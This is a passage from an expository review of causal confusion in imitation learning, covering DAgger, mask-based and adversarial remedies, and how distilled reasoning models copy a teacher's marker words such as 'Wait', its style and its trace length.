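The expert's answers also help when the expert saw something that the learner can't see, as with the car whose sensors missed a stop sign. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such failures delusions, in which an agent "mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task". It proposes training the agent on what the expert would have done in the agent's place, so that the agent learns not to treat its own past actions as clues to what the expert knew.

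Wen and colleagues tested DAgger on the simulated robots whose policies had copied their last action. In Walker2d, 1,000 expert answers raised the average reward from 592 to 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428. They didn't report whether the DAgger policies' actions became harder to predict from earlier actions, so it isn't certain that the improvement came from less copying.

### Asking only the questions that matter

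DAgger needs an expert who will keep answering queries. A human driver can end up giving split-second steering commands to a car that doesn't respond to them, which Spencer and colleagues consider impractical in many settings. Most of the answers are also uninformative. When the road is clear and the light is off, a policy that relies on the road and one that relies on the light both predict that the driver won't brake, so the driver's answer can't show which is right.

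Foster and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one state to a task. The expert never visits this state, but it would immediately reveal which of two rules the expert follows. A learner that deliberately goes there needs only a few runs to identify the rule. DAgger does no better than cloning because nothing in it directs the learner to that state.

De Haan and colleagues built a method for finding informative states. Each of the n inputs either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. Each graph can be written as a mask of n ones and zeros, and multiplying the inputs by the mask sets the supposed nuisance features to zero.

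Training a separate policy for every mask would be hopeless. MountainCar with the previous action added has only 3 inputs and 8 masks, but Hopper has 14 inputs and 16,384 masks. De Haan and colleagues therefore train one network,

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G]),$$

where X is the observation, G is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies them item by item. The network also receives G itself, so it can distinguish an input that is really zero from one that the mask has hidden. At each training step, the computer draws a mask at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from what is left. Afterwards, the developer can obtain the policy for any mask by feeding in that mask.

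De Haan and colleagues offer two ways to find out which mask is right.

If an expert is available, they run a mixture of the masked policies and collect the states it reaches. They then score each state by how much the policies disagree there:

$$D(X) = \mathbb{E}_G\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_G(X),\, \pi_{\text{mix}}(X)\big)\right].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and π_mix is the average of all the policies. Suppose there are two masks, one that keeps the road and one that keeps the light. When a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, the road policy gives braking a probability of 95 percent and the light policy gives it 3 percent, so D is about 0.53. On a clear road with the light off, both give a probability near 3 percent, so D is almost zero. The expert answers only for the states with the highest D, and the masks whose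 policies best predict those answers become more probable.

If no expert is available, the developer can evaluate the policies by running them. The computer draws a mask, the policy for that mask performs the task once, and the developer records the total reward. Masks that lead to higher rewards become more likely in later draws. The developer doesn't need to know which actions earned the reward, but this mode does require a reward, unlike pure imitation.

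In both modes, De Haan and colleagues assume that a mask's score is the sum of a separate contribution from each input it keeps, and they estimate these contributions by linear regression. With 30 inputs, this means fitting 31 numbers instead of testing about a billion masks. The assumption could mislead if two inputs were useful only in combination.

In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies for a few tens of episodes closed most of the gap to a policy that had never seen the previous action. The chosen masks kept the true causes and left out the previous action. Adversarial imitation needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper.

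Expert queries also identified the right masks in both tasks, and led to more reward than DAgger with the same small number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. The difference makes sense because the targeted queries are used only to select among policies already trained on the demonstrations, while DAgger uses the expert's answers to train the policy itself.

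### Where the search for a mask fails

In the three Atari games, the observation is an image, and masking single pixels would be useless. De Haan and colleagues therefore first trained a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping that each number would describe one thing, such as the ball's position. In Pong and UpNDown, running the policies then produced one that performed as well as a policy that used the same compression without the symbol for the previous action. In Enduro, running the policies helped considerably. When the researchers replaced the numbers that the Pong mask had discarded with random values and redrew the image, the ball and paddles stayed in place and only the symbol changed.

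Expert queries did not work in any of the games, which were the most complex tests. Only the mode that requires a reward succeeded there. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor substitute for reward. For example, a policy could match the expert in nearly every frame of Pong and still miss the ball.

The method also depends on inputs that separate causes from nuisance features. To test this, the researchers rotated the three inputs in MountainCar so that each new input mixed all three. No information was lost, but no mask could remove the previous action without also removing part of something the policy needed. The reward fell from −140 to −165 with expert queries and from −137 to −145 with policy execution.

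Wen and colleagues ran the method on their own simulated robots. With 100 episodes of interaction, it got a lower reward than plain cloning in all four tasks where they could run it (145 against 293 in Hopper). They could not run it on Ant and Humanoid, which had too many inputs. They attribute the poor results to the step that is supposed to separate the inputs.

Even perfect separation wouldn't solve every case, because a mask has to keep or remove an input for the whole task, and both choices are wrong for the speed of the stalled cars in CARLA.

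### Remedies without an expert on call

Wen and colleagues remove only the information about the previous action that the policy doesn't need. In their policy, an encoder turns recent observations into features, and a second network chooses an action from those features. They train a third network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the features, and they train the encoder to make that prediction fail.

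Removing every trace of the previous action from the features would make them of little use for choosing the current action, because the expert's previous and current actions are often nearly the same. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the current action as an input. The adversary can then use whatever the two actions have in common without getting it from the features, so the encoder has no incentive to remove that shared information. They also add noise to the features, which discourages the encoder from passing on unnecessary information.

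The table shows the average rewards in four of their six tasks. "Queries" are answers from the expert.

| | Plain cloning | With the adversary | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,090 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 978 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 701 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,080 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

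The adversary did at least as well with no queries as DAgger did with 100. It also made the robots' actions harder to predict from earlier ones in all six tasks, which is direct evidence of less copying. In Hopper, the prediction error about doubled, though it stayed well below the expert's. No method solved Humanoid, where the expert scored 4,963, the adversary 671, and DAgger 812 even with 500,000 queries. Wen and colleagues add that the adversarial method has not yet significantly improved policies that work from images.

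A developer using the adversary has to know in advance that the previous action is the problem. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, try to discover the nuisance features automatically. Their method relies on developers usually being able to choose how a task begins, even if they can't control what happens later.

In the middle of a drive, nearly all variables are correlated through their shared past, but the first step has no past. If the developer chooses the car's starting position and speed at random, the brake light in the first frame can't be related to either of them. The expert then demonstrates the task from many random starts. For each feature of the first observation, a statistical test checks whether any part of the starting state is related both to that feature and to one of the expert's next few actions. If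 no part is, the method masks the feature for the whole task.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost never masks a feature that the expert really uses. They assume, among other things, that the expert's rule doesn't change over time and that the expert responds only to features that reflect the underlying state. The method can still leave nuisance features in place. For example, a pedestrian's shadow and the driver's braking both depend on where the pedestrian starts, so the shadow would pass the test even if the driver never looks at it.

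They tested the method on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and on Reacher, a two-jointed arm. In both, they drew the expert's previous action into a corner of the image. The masked policies did much better than plain cloning. In CartPole, they came close to a policy for which a person had covered that corner by hand. In Reacher, a gap remained, probably because the compressed image features still mixed the previous action with information the policy needed.

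The human teacher can also say what matters. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup. If a bowl stands 20 centimeters to the left of the cup in every demonstration, then "go to the cup" and "go 20 centimeters to the right of the bowl" fit the data equally well, and so does any average of the two. More demonstrations with the same arrangement can't show which rule is correct, and the robot misses the cup when someone moves the bowl.

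In their system, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the important objects and describes the task aloud while demonstrating it. Software finds the objects the teacher marked or mentioned and blacks out the rest of each image. The robot learns the task from these masked images, and some of its internal features also have to match the positions of the markers. Another network then learns to produce the same features from ordinary images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech after training. In the user study, people took less than 15 seconds to attach the markers.

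In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a red block. The demonstrations showed the block only on the left and right sides of the table. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained with CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle of the table, while robots trained by five other methods succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. The difference was smaller on the left and right sides, where the robot trained with CIVIL succeeded more than 80 percent of the time and the others more than 50 percent.

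Some of that advantage may come from extra data. CIVIL also trained on images of other random arrangements, labelled with the block's position but not with actions, and most of the competing methods had no similar data. The other robots may also have failed simply because they had never seen a block in the middle of the table. Dai and colleagues mention overfitting to the familiar positions and reliance on irrelevant objects as possible causes, but the success rates can't distinguish between them.

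## What counts as a nuisance feature in a reasoning trace

The brake light is easy to recognise as a nuisance feature because the pedal clearly switches it on. No nuisance feature in a reasoning trace is as obvious, so we first have to match the parts of a trace to the parts of the driving example.

### From driving to writing

The prefix again serves as the observation and the next token as the action, although it is often more useful here to treat a whole step, such as one line of a calculation, as the action. De Haan and colleagues describe a link from past actions to the present observation. That link is more direct in a trace because the prefix contains every earlier action word for word. The student can read the last action there, whereas a driving policy has to infer it from a light or from two camera frames.

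When the student generates its own trace, it conditions on its own earlier tokens instead of the teacher's, and this feedback can lead to loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on walks through a graph, in which the walker either moves toward a goal or jumps back to the start. Only one training example in 1,000 was a walk that went back and forth between the same two points. The model behaved normally at first, but once it had gone back and forth for a while, its probability of doing so again rose toward 1.

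A camera can record most of a driver's reasons for braking, but a teacher model's reasons for what it writes lie partly in its internal computation, the values it calculates from the prefix and never writes down. Suppose this computation detects a multiplication error, and the teacher then writes "Wait" and corrects it. The computation causes both the word and the correction, but only these two effects appear in the trace. The student can therefore learn that corrections follow "Wait" without learning when to write "Wait".

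The teacher computed everything from the same prefix that the student receives, so a student with enough capacity and training could compute it too. A student that can't is in the case Spencer and colleagues described, where the policy observes everything the expert responds to but can't represent the expert's rule. If the student can't detect errors, the effect is the same as if the teacher's error detection were hidden from it.

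### A student that cannot detect errors

In an invented example, a teacher writes 1,000 steps, gets 100 of them wrong, and detects every error. It writes "Wait" after 90 percent of the wrong steps and 10 percent of the correct ones. The student can't tell wrong steps from correct ones, so it can at best write "Wait" at the teacher's overall rate of 18 percent.

| | "Wait" after the 100 wrong steps | "Wait" after the 900 correct steps | Total | Share that follow an error |
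|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| Student | 18 | 162 | 180 | 10% |

The teacher and the student each write "Wait" 180 times, but the student's "Wait" carries no information about whether the preceding step is wrong. One in ten of the student's steps is wrong whether or not "Wait" follows.

The loss hardly shows this. On the choice between writing "Wait" and writing something else, a perfect copy of the teacher has an average loss of 0.325, because the teacher itself is partly random. The blind student has a loss of 0.471. A student that gives the word a probability of 1 percent everywhere has a loss of 0.84. Training therefore pushes the student strongly to match how often the teacher writes the word, and less strongly to write it in the right places.

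The blind student's loss is 0.146 higher per choice than the perfect copy's. If such a choice comes up once every 50 tokens, this adds about 0.003 to the average loss per token. If the overall loss is 0.4, that is less than one percent, and a developer would not notice it.

Held-out loss can still reveal the fault if the developer compares the student with the teacher only at the ends of steps. The teacher's loss comes from scoring its own text, which gives the 0.325. This comparison shows that the student is missing something the teacher uses, but not what it is, and the developer has to know in advance which tokens to compare.

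Suppose the student then solves problems by itself and gets 300 of 1,000 steps wrong. It still writes "Wait" 180 times, 54 times after an error and 126 times after a correct step, and misses the other 246 errors. If it had learned the teacher's rule, it would write "Wait" 340 times, because it would have more errors to catch. Developers should therefore worry if a student makes more mistakes than its teacher but writes "Wait" equally often.

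Misplaced "Wait"s can also lead a student to change correct results. If the teacher changes its result exactly when it has detected an error, a change follows half of its "Wait"s. A student that copies this rate would change 63 correct results and 27 wrong ones. Kang and colleagues found that real teachers mostly confirm their earlier results, so a real student would probably change fewer correct results and leave more errors uncorrected.

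### When "Wait" becomes the safest word

The student's uncertainty about the next step can make it overuse "Wait" even more. Suppose that after a correct step, the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 10 percent and gives the other 90 percent to a single next step. The student gives "Wait" 18 percent and splits the other 82 percent equally among ten possible next steps. Each of these gets only 8.2 percent, so "Wait" is the most probable continuation. If the developer has the student always choose its most probable token, it will write "Wait" at every such point, although the teacher would do so only 10 percent of the time.

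Pipis and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose there are n kinds of situation, each with a different correct action. In every situation, the teacher takes the correct action with probability 1 − p and the same easy action with probability p. A learner that can't tell the situations apart minimises its loss by assigning probability p to the easy action and (1 − p)/n to each of the others. In their graph, the walker has to choose among 5 paths at one junction, and the easy action is to jump back to the start. When p is 0.3, each path gets probability 0.14, so jumping back is the most probable action. A model trained on these walks reached the goal only 5.48 percent of the time when it always took its most probable action, compared with the 20 percent it would get by picking a path at random.

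Distilled models show a similar pattern. On competition mathematics problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating itself in 30 percent of its responses when it always chose the most probable token, compared with 4 percent for its teacher, QwQ-32B. In one case, Pipis and colleagues had the teacher take over just before the student's final loop, and the teacher made substantial progress, so the student had missed a workable way to continue from the same text. Choosing tokens more randomly removes most of the loops, but the student's responses remain longer than the teacher's.

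### Injecting an error

One can test a real model for this blindness by putting an error into the prefix and checking whether "Wait" becomes more likely. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inherited, Not Invented* with OLMo-3, a family of models whose developers have released every stage of training. For each problem, they prepared a series of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error, let the model continue from each, and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

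The 7-billion-parameter base model wrote the word after 47.1 percent of the prefixes with an error and 19.9 percent of those without. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 percent. A blind student would write it equally often in both cases, so even the base model isn't blind. The base model hardly used the word until a late stage of training, when the developers added reasoning traces to its data, so it seems to have learned much of this by predicting other models' traces.

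Kou and colleagues also tested versions that had trained directly on traces. They summarise each result as d′, which converts the two rates to standard deviations and subtracts one from the other. It is 0 for the blind student above and about 2.6 for its teacher. Before reinforcement learning, the OLMo-3 models scored 0.82 at 7 billion parameters and 0.97 at 32 billion, counting any word that signals a revision. The models can clearly detect some errors, but without the same figures for the models that wrote the traces, we can't tell how much of their teachers' ability they failed to learn. The test also covers only arithmetic slips.

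### Candidate nuisance features

"Wait" is only one candidate nuisance feature. A feature of the prefix is a nuisance feature in the full sense if changing it does not affect the teacher's reasoning, and a student is causally confused if the same change affects its own reasoning. Each row of the table therefore describes a change to make to the prefix for both models.

| Feature | Why it accompanies the teacher's next step | What an intervention would have to show |
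|---|---|---|
| Marker words ("Wait", "Hmm") | The teacher writes them when it has found a problem, and a correction often follows | Insert the word after a correct step, or delete it after a wrong one. The teacher reaches the same result as before, but the student's result changes |
| Length | Most traces of a given type run to a similar length before the teacher answers | Pad an unfinished trace with empty remarks. The teacher carries on working, but the student gives an answer |
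| Layout | The teacher sets out finished work in a fixed way, for example with numbered steps | Give unfinished work the layout of finished work. The teacher completes it, but the student treats it as complete |
| Position of the answer | The answer is usually the last number in the trace | Add an irrelevant number after the correct result. The teacher still reports the result, but the student reports the last number |
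| Cues in the question | Phrases such as "how many ways" tend to go with certain methods | Keep the phrase but change the problem so that the method no longer works. The teacher changes method, but the student doesn't |

If both the student and its teacher change their answers, the student may have copied the teacher faithfully, including a weakness. If neither does, the feature is harmless for that purpose, however often the student reproduces it. According to Kou and colleagues, 13 of 14 models trained on reasoning traces started using "wait", which their base models hardly used. The other model often started sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. This shows that students copy marker words, but not that they rely on them.

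Some of these features are hard to change in isolation. Padding a trace makes it longer, but it also gives the model more tokens to compute with and moves the useful results further back. A careful test would compare several kinds of padding. It is also unclear what a trace's length measures. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to the common practice of using it as a measure of the problem's difficulty or the model's effort.

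### Earlier words are real causes

The comparison with driving is weakest because the brake light has no effect on the driver, whereas the teacher computes each token from all the earlier ones, including its own "Wait". Writing "Wait" may make the teacher more likely to revise its work. If so, the word is partly an effect of detecting an error and partly a cause of correcting it, and a student that revises after "Wait" has learned a causal link that exists in the teacher.

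Almost any change to a prefix will shift the teacher's next-token probabilities a little, so no feature of a trace is a nuisance feature in de Haan and colleagues' strict sense, which requires that it have no influence on the expert. We therefore have to choose an outcome, such as the next numerical result or the final answer, and ask how much the feature influences it. For example, a marker word could strongly affect the wording of the next sentence while barely affecting the answer.

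Kou and colleagues tried to measure the influence of "Wait" by inserting it after correct steps. For the final OLMo-3 model trained by reinforcement learning, a second language model used as a judge flagged a revision in 20.8 percent of cases after "Wait" and 5.5 percent after the neutral word "Next". For the base model, the figures were 11.7 and 5.0 percent. This suggests that the word has an effect, but when human experts checked 40 cases, the judge had flagged only about 27 percent of the revisions they found. An automatic count of changed values was also unreliable, so the result is inconclusive.

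Some evidence suggests that models can do without words such as "Wait" and "Hmm." *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that blocking such words while the model writes made reasoning more efficient. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "Wait" by training it on 512 traces, and then applied reinforcement learning. The word almost disappeared while accuracy rose from 43.9 to 68.2 percent. The model may still have been checking its work in other words, or without writing the checks out.

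The same word can also serve different purposes within a trace. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut traces short at many points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer. In traces that reach the correct answer, this probability tends to jump. When "wait" appears before the jump, the model is usually reconsidering its approach, while after the jump it is usually rechecking a result it has already settled on. If the earlier occurrences influence the answer and the later ones don't, only the later ones are nuisance features.

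Hwang and colleagues found that "wait" matched these jumps less closely in a student trained on about 1,000 traces than in one trained on about 800,000. We would expect this if the first student had learned the word better than its use, but it is only a correlation. At the start of a paragraph, the student with more data gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.75 percent in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.40 percent in traces that ended in a correct one. The word may not have caused any of those failures, since hard problems lead to both more rechecking and more wrong answers.

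A trace also hides fewer causes than a driving log, which records that the driver braked but not why. When a teacher writes that 20 × 23 is 460, that 3 × 23 is 69, and that the difference is 391, the student can see the intermediate results and learn to compute each from what comes before. This advantage depends on the teacher actually using the steps it writes.

### Taking one's own words as evidence

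Some causes may remain hidden however much the teacher writes. *Shaking the foundations* illustrates the delusions that can follow with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The recordings leave out what the expert was told, so they show the expert opening each box half the time and always finding the prize.

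A model trained on these recordings correctly predicts that a prize follows whichever box the expert opens. But when the model chooses, it picks a box at random and still predicts a prize with certainty. It has learned P(prize | box 1) = 1, but the correct probability for its own choice is P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½.

In a longer version, there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a model that has learned to predict this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best should fall from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Instead it rises to 33 percent, because the model treats its own choice as the expert's, and an expert's choice is stronger evidence than one loss. In two of three sample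 runs of 20 rounds, such a model settled on the wrong machine. When it treated its past choices as interventions instead, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), the paper behind Swamy's example of the car that keeps turning, trained learners on the same kind of problem. In one setting, the learner trained only on the expert's recordings picked a machine at random and never switched. Learners that also practised matched the expert whenever the problem was solvable. A slight change to the problem could make the failure appear or disappear, so it was hard to predict.

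Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give an example from language in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A model is asked about a research paper whose author it can't identify. It guesses "Maxwell", and the name becomes part of its prefix. In the training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as though Maxwell were the author.

The same could happen in trace distillation if the teacher knows facts that the student doesn't. A "Maxwell" written by the teacher is good evidence about the author in a way that one written by the student is not. A mathematics question usually contains everything needed to find the answer. *Shaking the foundations* notes that delusions matter little when the observations are informative enough, so we should expect fewer of them in arithmetic than in recalling facts, provided the student can use the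 information. A student that can't check a product may trust it because the products in the teacher's traces were nearly always right.

Developers can also hide causes unintentionally, for example by giving the teacher search results or a reference solution and leaving these out of the training text. The student then can't always recover what the teacher based its steps on, however much data or capacity it has. Keeping only traces with correct answers has a similar effect, because it removes those in which the teacher guessed wrong and didn't correct the guess. In the remaining traces, any guess the teacher doesn't revise is right.

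Douglas and colleagues use a card game to show another effect of learning from successes. Players choose a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners started with a diamond. A student trained on the winners will therefore start with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would win every time it did. It avoids the better opening because the random players who started with a diamond usually chose a heart later and lost. If the student repeatedly retrains on its own wins, the share of games it starts with a diamond rises to a half, then to two thirds, and eventually approaches 1. A student that learns from a mediocre teacher's correct traces could similarly avoid good methods that the teacher usually failed to carry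 out.

### What imitation can still teach

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that learning only from recordings is less limiting than these examples suggest. In its experiments, an expert faced a new system of five variables in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The learner trained by behavioural cloning on recordings of these episodes.

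In the training data, variable D never influenced variable E. The learner then acted in systems where D was a main influence on E. It experimented, discovered the link, and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules based on correlations. It had learned how to discover causal links, which is more useful than a fixed list of them.

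Reasoning traces contain similar records. A teacher that substitutes its solution back into an equation runs a small experiment and records the result. A student could learn this procedure and apply it to its own errors, including kinds the teacher never made. The blind student in the "Wait" example would no longer need to detect that a step is wrong before checking it, because it could recalculate the step and compare the results.

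Explanations can help a learner choose between features that always occur together. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' tasks, the correct object differed from the others in color, shape and texture at once, so learners couldn't tell from the recordings which difference mattered. Some learners also had to predict a written explanation that mentioned only one feature, such as shape or texture. When the researchers later separated the features, these learners chose the object that was unique in the feature their explanations had mentioned. A trace offers something similar when the teacher follows "Wait" with a reason, such as "3 × 23 is 69, not 66", because the student has to predict the reason as well as the word.

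Lampinen and colleagues present this result as a complement to the work on delusions, according to which an agent can't in general learn to imitate an expert from demonstrations alone. The two results are compatible because Lampinen's learners could run their own experiments after training and had learned how from the recordings, while the model in the box example gets only one choice and can't look inside first. Lampinen and colleagues also say that confounding remains a difficulty, that their systems were small, and that active practice will generally work better.

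The explanations in their experiments were also always relevant, because the researchers wrote them to point to the feature they wanted the learner to use. A teacher's stated reasons may not be relevant. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model's "aha" or "wait a minute" shouldn't be read as a report of a sudden change inside it, as it might be in a person. The injected errors show that "wait" does depend on the preceding work, so it carries some information. But the learners in the color, shape and texture task followed whichever feature the explanations mentioned, so a student whose teacher gives the wrong reason for a correction could learn to rely on the wrong feature.

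## Evidence that students copy style and length

After writing "Wait, let me check", a student may redo the multiplication, which is a useful habit, or it may just add "Yes, that's right", which copies only the style. Counting marker words doesn't distinguish the two cases, and neither does measuring length if the second student adds enough empty remarks. Most experiments on what students copy measure marker words, length and final accuracy, so their results often fit either description.

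Students can also copy a teacher's style and its reasoning habits together. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) studied models that can either think at length before answering or answer directly. With thinking switched off, some students that had learned from a teacher in thinking mode still wrote a thinking marker in up to 69.9 percent of their outputs. The marker has no use in that mode, but these students' direct answers had also improved, apparently because they had started to reason even with thinking switched off.

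### GPT-4o writing in the style of R1

*Style over Substance*, by Lippmann and Yang (2025), is the best-known attempt to separate style from content. They searched 16,710 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 had solved its problem, and found four kinds of phrases that signal a change of direction, which they call pivots.

| Kind of pivot | Examples | Average number per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Realization | "Wait", "Oh" | 19.0 |
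| Exploration | "What if", "Another approach" | 16.1 |
| Verification | "Let me check" | 1.4 |
| Integration | "Now I see how", "Therefore" | 67.6 |

About two thirds of the pivots belong to the last kind, which includes "Therefore". That word appears in almost any worked solution, so the total count only loosely measures what is distinctive about R1.

Lippmann and Yang then made two training sets from the same pool of questions in mathematics, science, logic and coding. R1 wrote the traces for one set, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without R1's special training in reasoning, wrote those for the other. The researchers gave GPT-4o a list of the four kinds of pivot and told it to restate the problem, explore approaches, verify results and combine them, backtracking as much as possible. Both models had up to five attempts at each question, and the researchers kept the first correct one. Each final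 set had 18,242 traces. GPT-4o's traces were close to R1's by the researchers' measures, averaging 2,101 tokens and 89.1 pivots, compared with 2,521 tokens and 93.4 pivots for R1's.

They trained three students on each set and tested them on MATH500 (500 competition problems), AIME 2024 (30 harder ones) and the hardest part of GPQA (198 science questions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last two columns are for variants of the training data, one with wrong final answers and one with no traces.

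| Student | Test | Before training | R1 traces | GPT-4o traces | GPT-4o traces, wrong answers | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH500 | 36.4 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 40.6 |
| | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| | GPQA | 26.3 | 31.3 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 26.9 |
| Ministral 8B | MATH500 | 52.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |
| | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
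| | GPQA | 28.8 | 38.9 | 34.8 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MATH500 | 76.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| | GPQA | 49.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 49.8 |

On MATH500, training on GPT-4o's traces gave Ministral 95 percent of the improvement that training on R1's traces did. The figure was 87 percent for Llama and 54 percent for Qwen. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns.

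The design doesn't isolate style, though. GPT-4o's traces contain competent reasoning, and every one reaches the correct answer. The prompt changed more than GPT-4o's wording, since it also had the model check its intermediate results, and GPT-4o's own score on MATH500 rose from 75.4 to 81.2 when it followed the prompt. There is no third set of traces in which GPT-4o solves the same questions in its usual way, so we can't tell how much the students gained from the pivots and how much from 18,000 correct worked solutions.

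One result suggests that the students gained something other than GPT-4o's skill. GPT-4o solved only 5 of the 30 AIME problems with the special prompt, but the Qwen student trained on its traces solved 14, and the Ministral student solved 10. The students may already have had more mathematical ability than their first scores showed, and the long exploratory traces may have let them use it. Keeping only correct traces may also have helped, because it removed GPT-4o's failures from the training data.

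In the wrong-answer variant, a smaller model supplied an incorrect answer in a similar format, such as 9.11 instead of 9.9, and the rest of the trace kept its style. All three students still improved on every test. The reasoning before the answer was still correct, so this is weaker evidence for the effect of style than it seems. Lippmann and Yang acknowledge this and say they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning.

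Putting wrong answers at the end of 2,100-token traces took away 16 of the 27.8 points that the Llama student had gained on MATH500. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the student reasoned less well, or reasoned equally well and then wrote an answer that didn't follow, as in its training data.

### Ten worked solutions

If students mostly learn a format, a few examples should be enough to teach it. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten worked solutions from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, repeated 20 times. The student's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 37.8 to 64.0 percent, close to the 66.7 percent of the best published method they cite. Ten solutions with incorrect answers raised the average almost as much, to 62.6 percent.

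Ten examples can't teach much mathematics, so the student must already have had most of the ability it showed after training. When the researchers increased the number of examples from each source from 10 to as many as 2,500, the average score stayed below its level at 10. The effect also depended on the student. Over six tests, Qwen2.5-14B rose from 46.6 to 56.2 percent, but DeepSeek-Math-7B rose only from 9.9 to 10.2, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B stayed at 59.2.

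Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from aligning the student's output with an expected format. They seem right that a higher score needn't mean new mathematical ability. But by format they mean the step-by-step solution itself, and writing out the steps helps even a student that has learned no new mathematics. When they trained the same model on ten bare answers, its average score fell to 8.3 percent, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 59.4 to 2.6 percent.

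The paper also gives brittleness as a reason to doubt that such models reason. In one test it cites, the score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points when researchers altered the problems in ways that made them harder. Yang and colleagues did not give altered problems to their own students, so this result doesn't show that copying a format makes a student brittle. They also trained their students on conventional solutions without self-correction, so their results provide little evidence about "Wait".

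Students may also have some ability to check their reasoning before distillation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traced sentences written by distilled models back to the teacher or to the original student. Sentences typical of the original student already included reflection and changes of approach, but these were more common in sentences that distillation had made more likely. If so, training on traces partly teaches the student to use an existing ability more often.

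### Length in the wrong places

A student that has learned why its teacher writes long traces should write longer ones on harder problems. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this using human solving times in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* The title's first phrase is a Chinese idiom about someone who tries to copy how people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets their own walk.

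Hu, Peng and colleagues compared 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, six of its distilled students, an instruction-tuned relative of each student, and DeepSeek-V3. The models solved short problems in arithmetic, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning and everyday causal judgment, which earlier researchers had timed people solving. For each model, they correlated the logarithms of the number of tokens and the human solving time. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for their relatives.

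The students wrote about as much as R1 on average, but their lengths on individual problems correlated with R1's at only 0.32. The correlation was 0.39 for the relatives, which had not trained on R1's traces, though that difference may be due to chance. This resembles the student that writes "Wait" as often as its teacher but can't tell where an error is.

Hu, Peng and colleagues also report a "Linear Inflation Law", according to which students lengthen their output by a factor of about 2.44 regardless of difficulty. Their measurements don't support this, because the 2.44 compares tokens per unit of accuracy, with both averaged over many problems, and so can't show how the lengthening varies between problems.

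The students' correlation with human time is also inconsistent with a fixed factor. If the students had multiplied the length of each of their relatives' traces by 2.44, every log length would have risen by the same 0.89, and the correlation would have stayed at 0.53. It is 0.34, so the lengthening must have varied between problems, and in a way that followed human effort poorly.

Other students do write more on harder problems. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 920 traces from R1. The trained student averaged 4,239 tokens on MATH500 (about 7 times its average before training), 13,975 on AIME 2024 (12 times) and 16,609 on a set of problems from the HMMT competition (17 times). This comparison is between whole sets of problems that differ greatly in difficulty, while Hu, Peng and colleagues looked at smaller differences among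 short problems. A student could distinguish an olympiad problem from a word problem but fail to identify which of two syllogisms needs more work.

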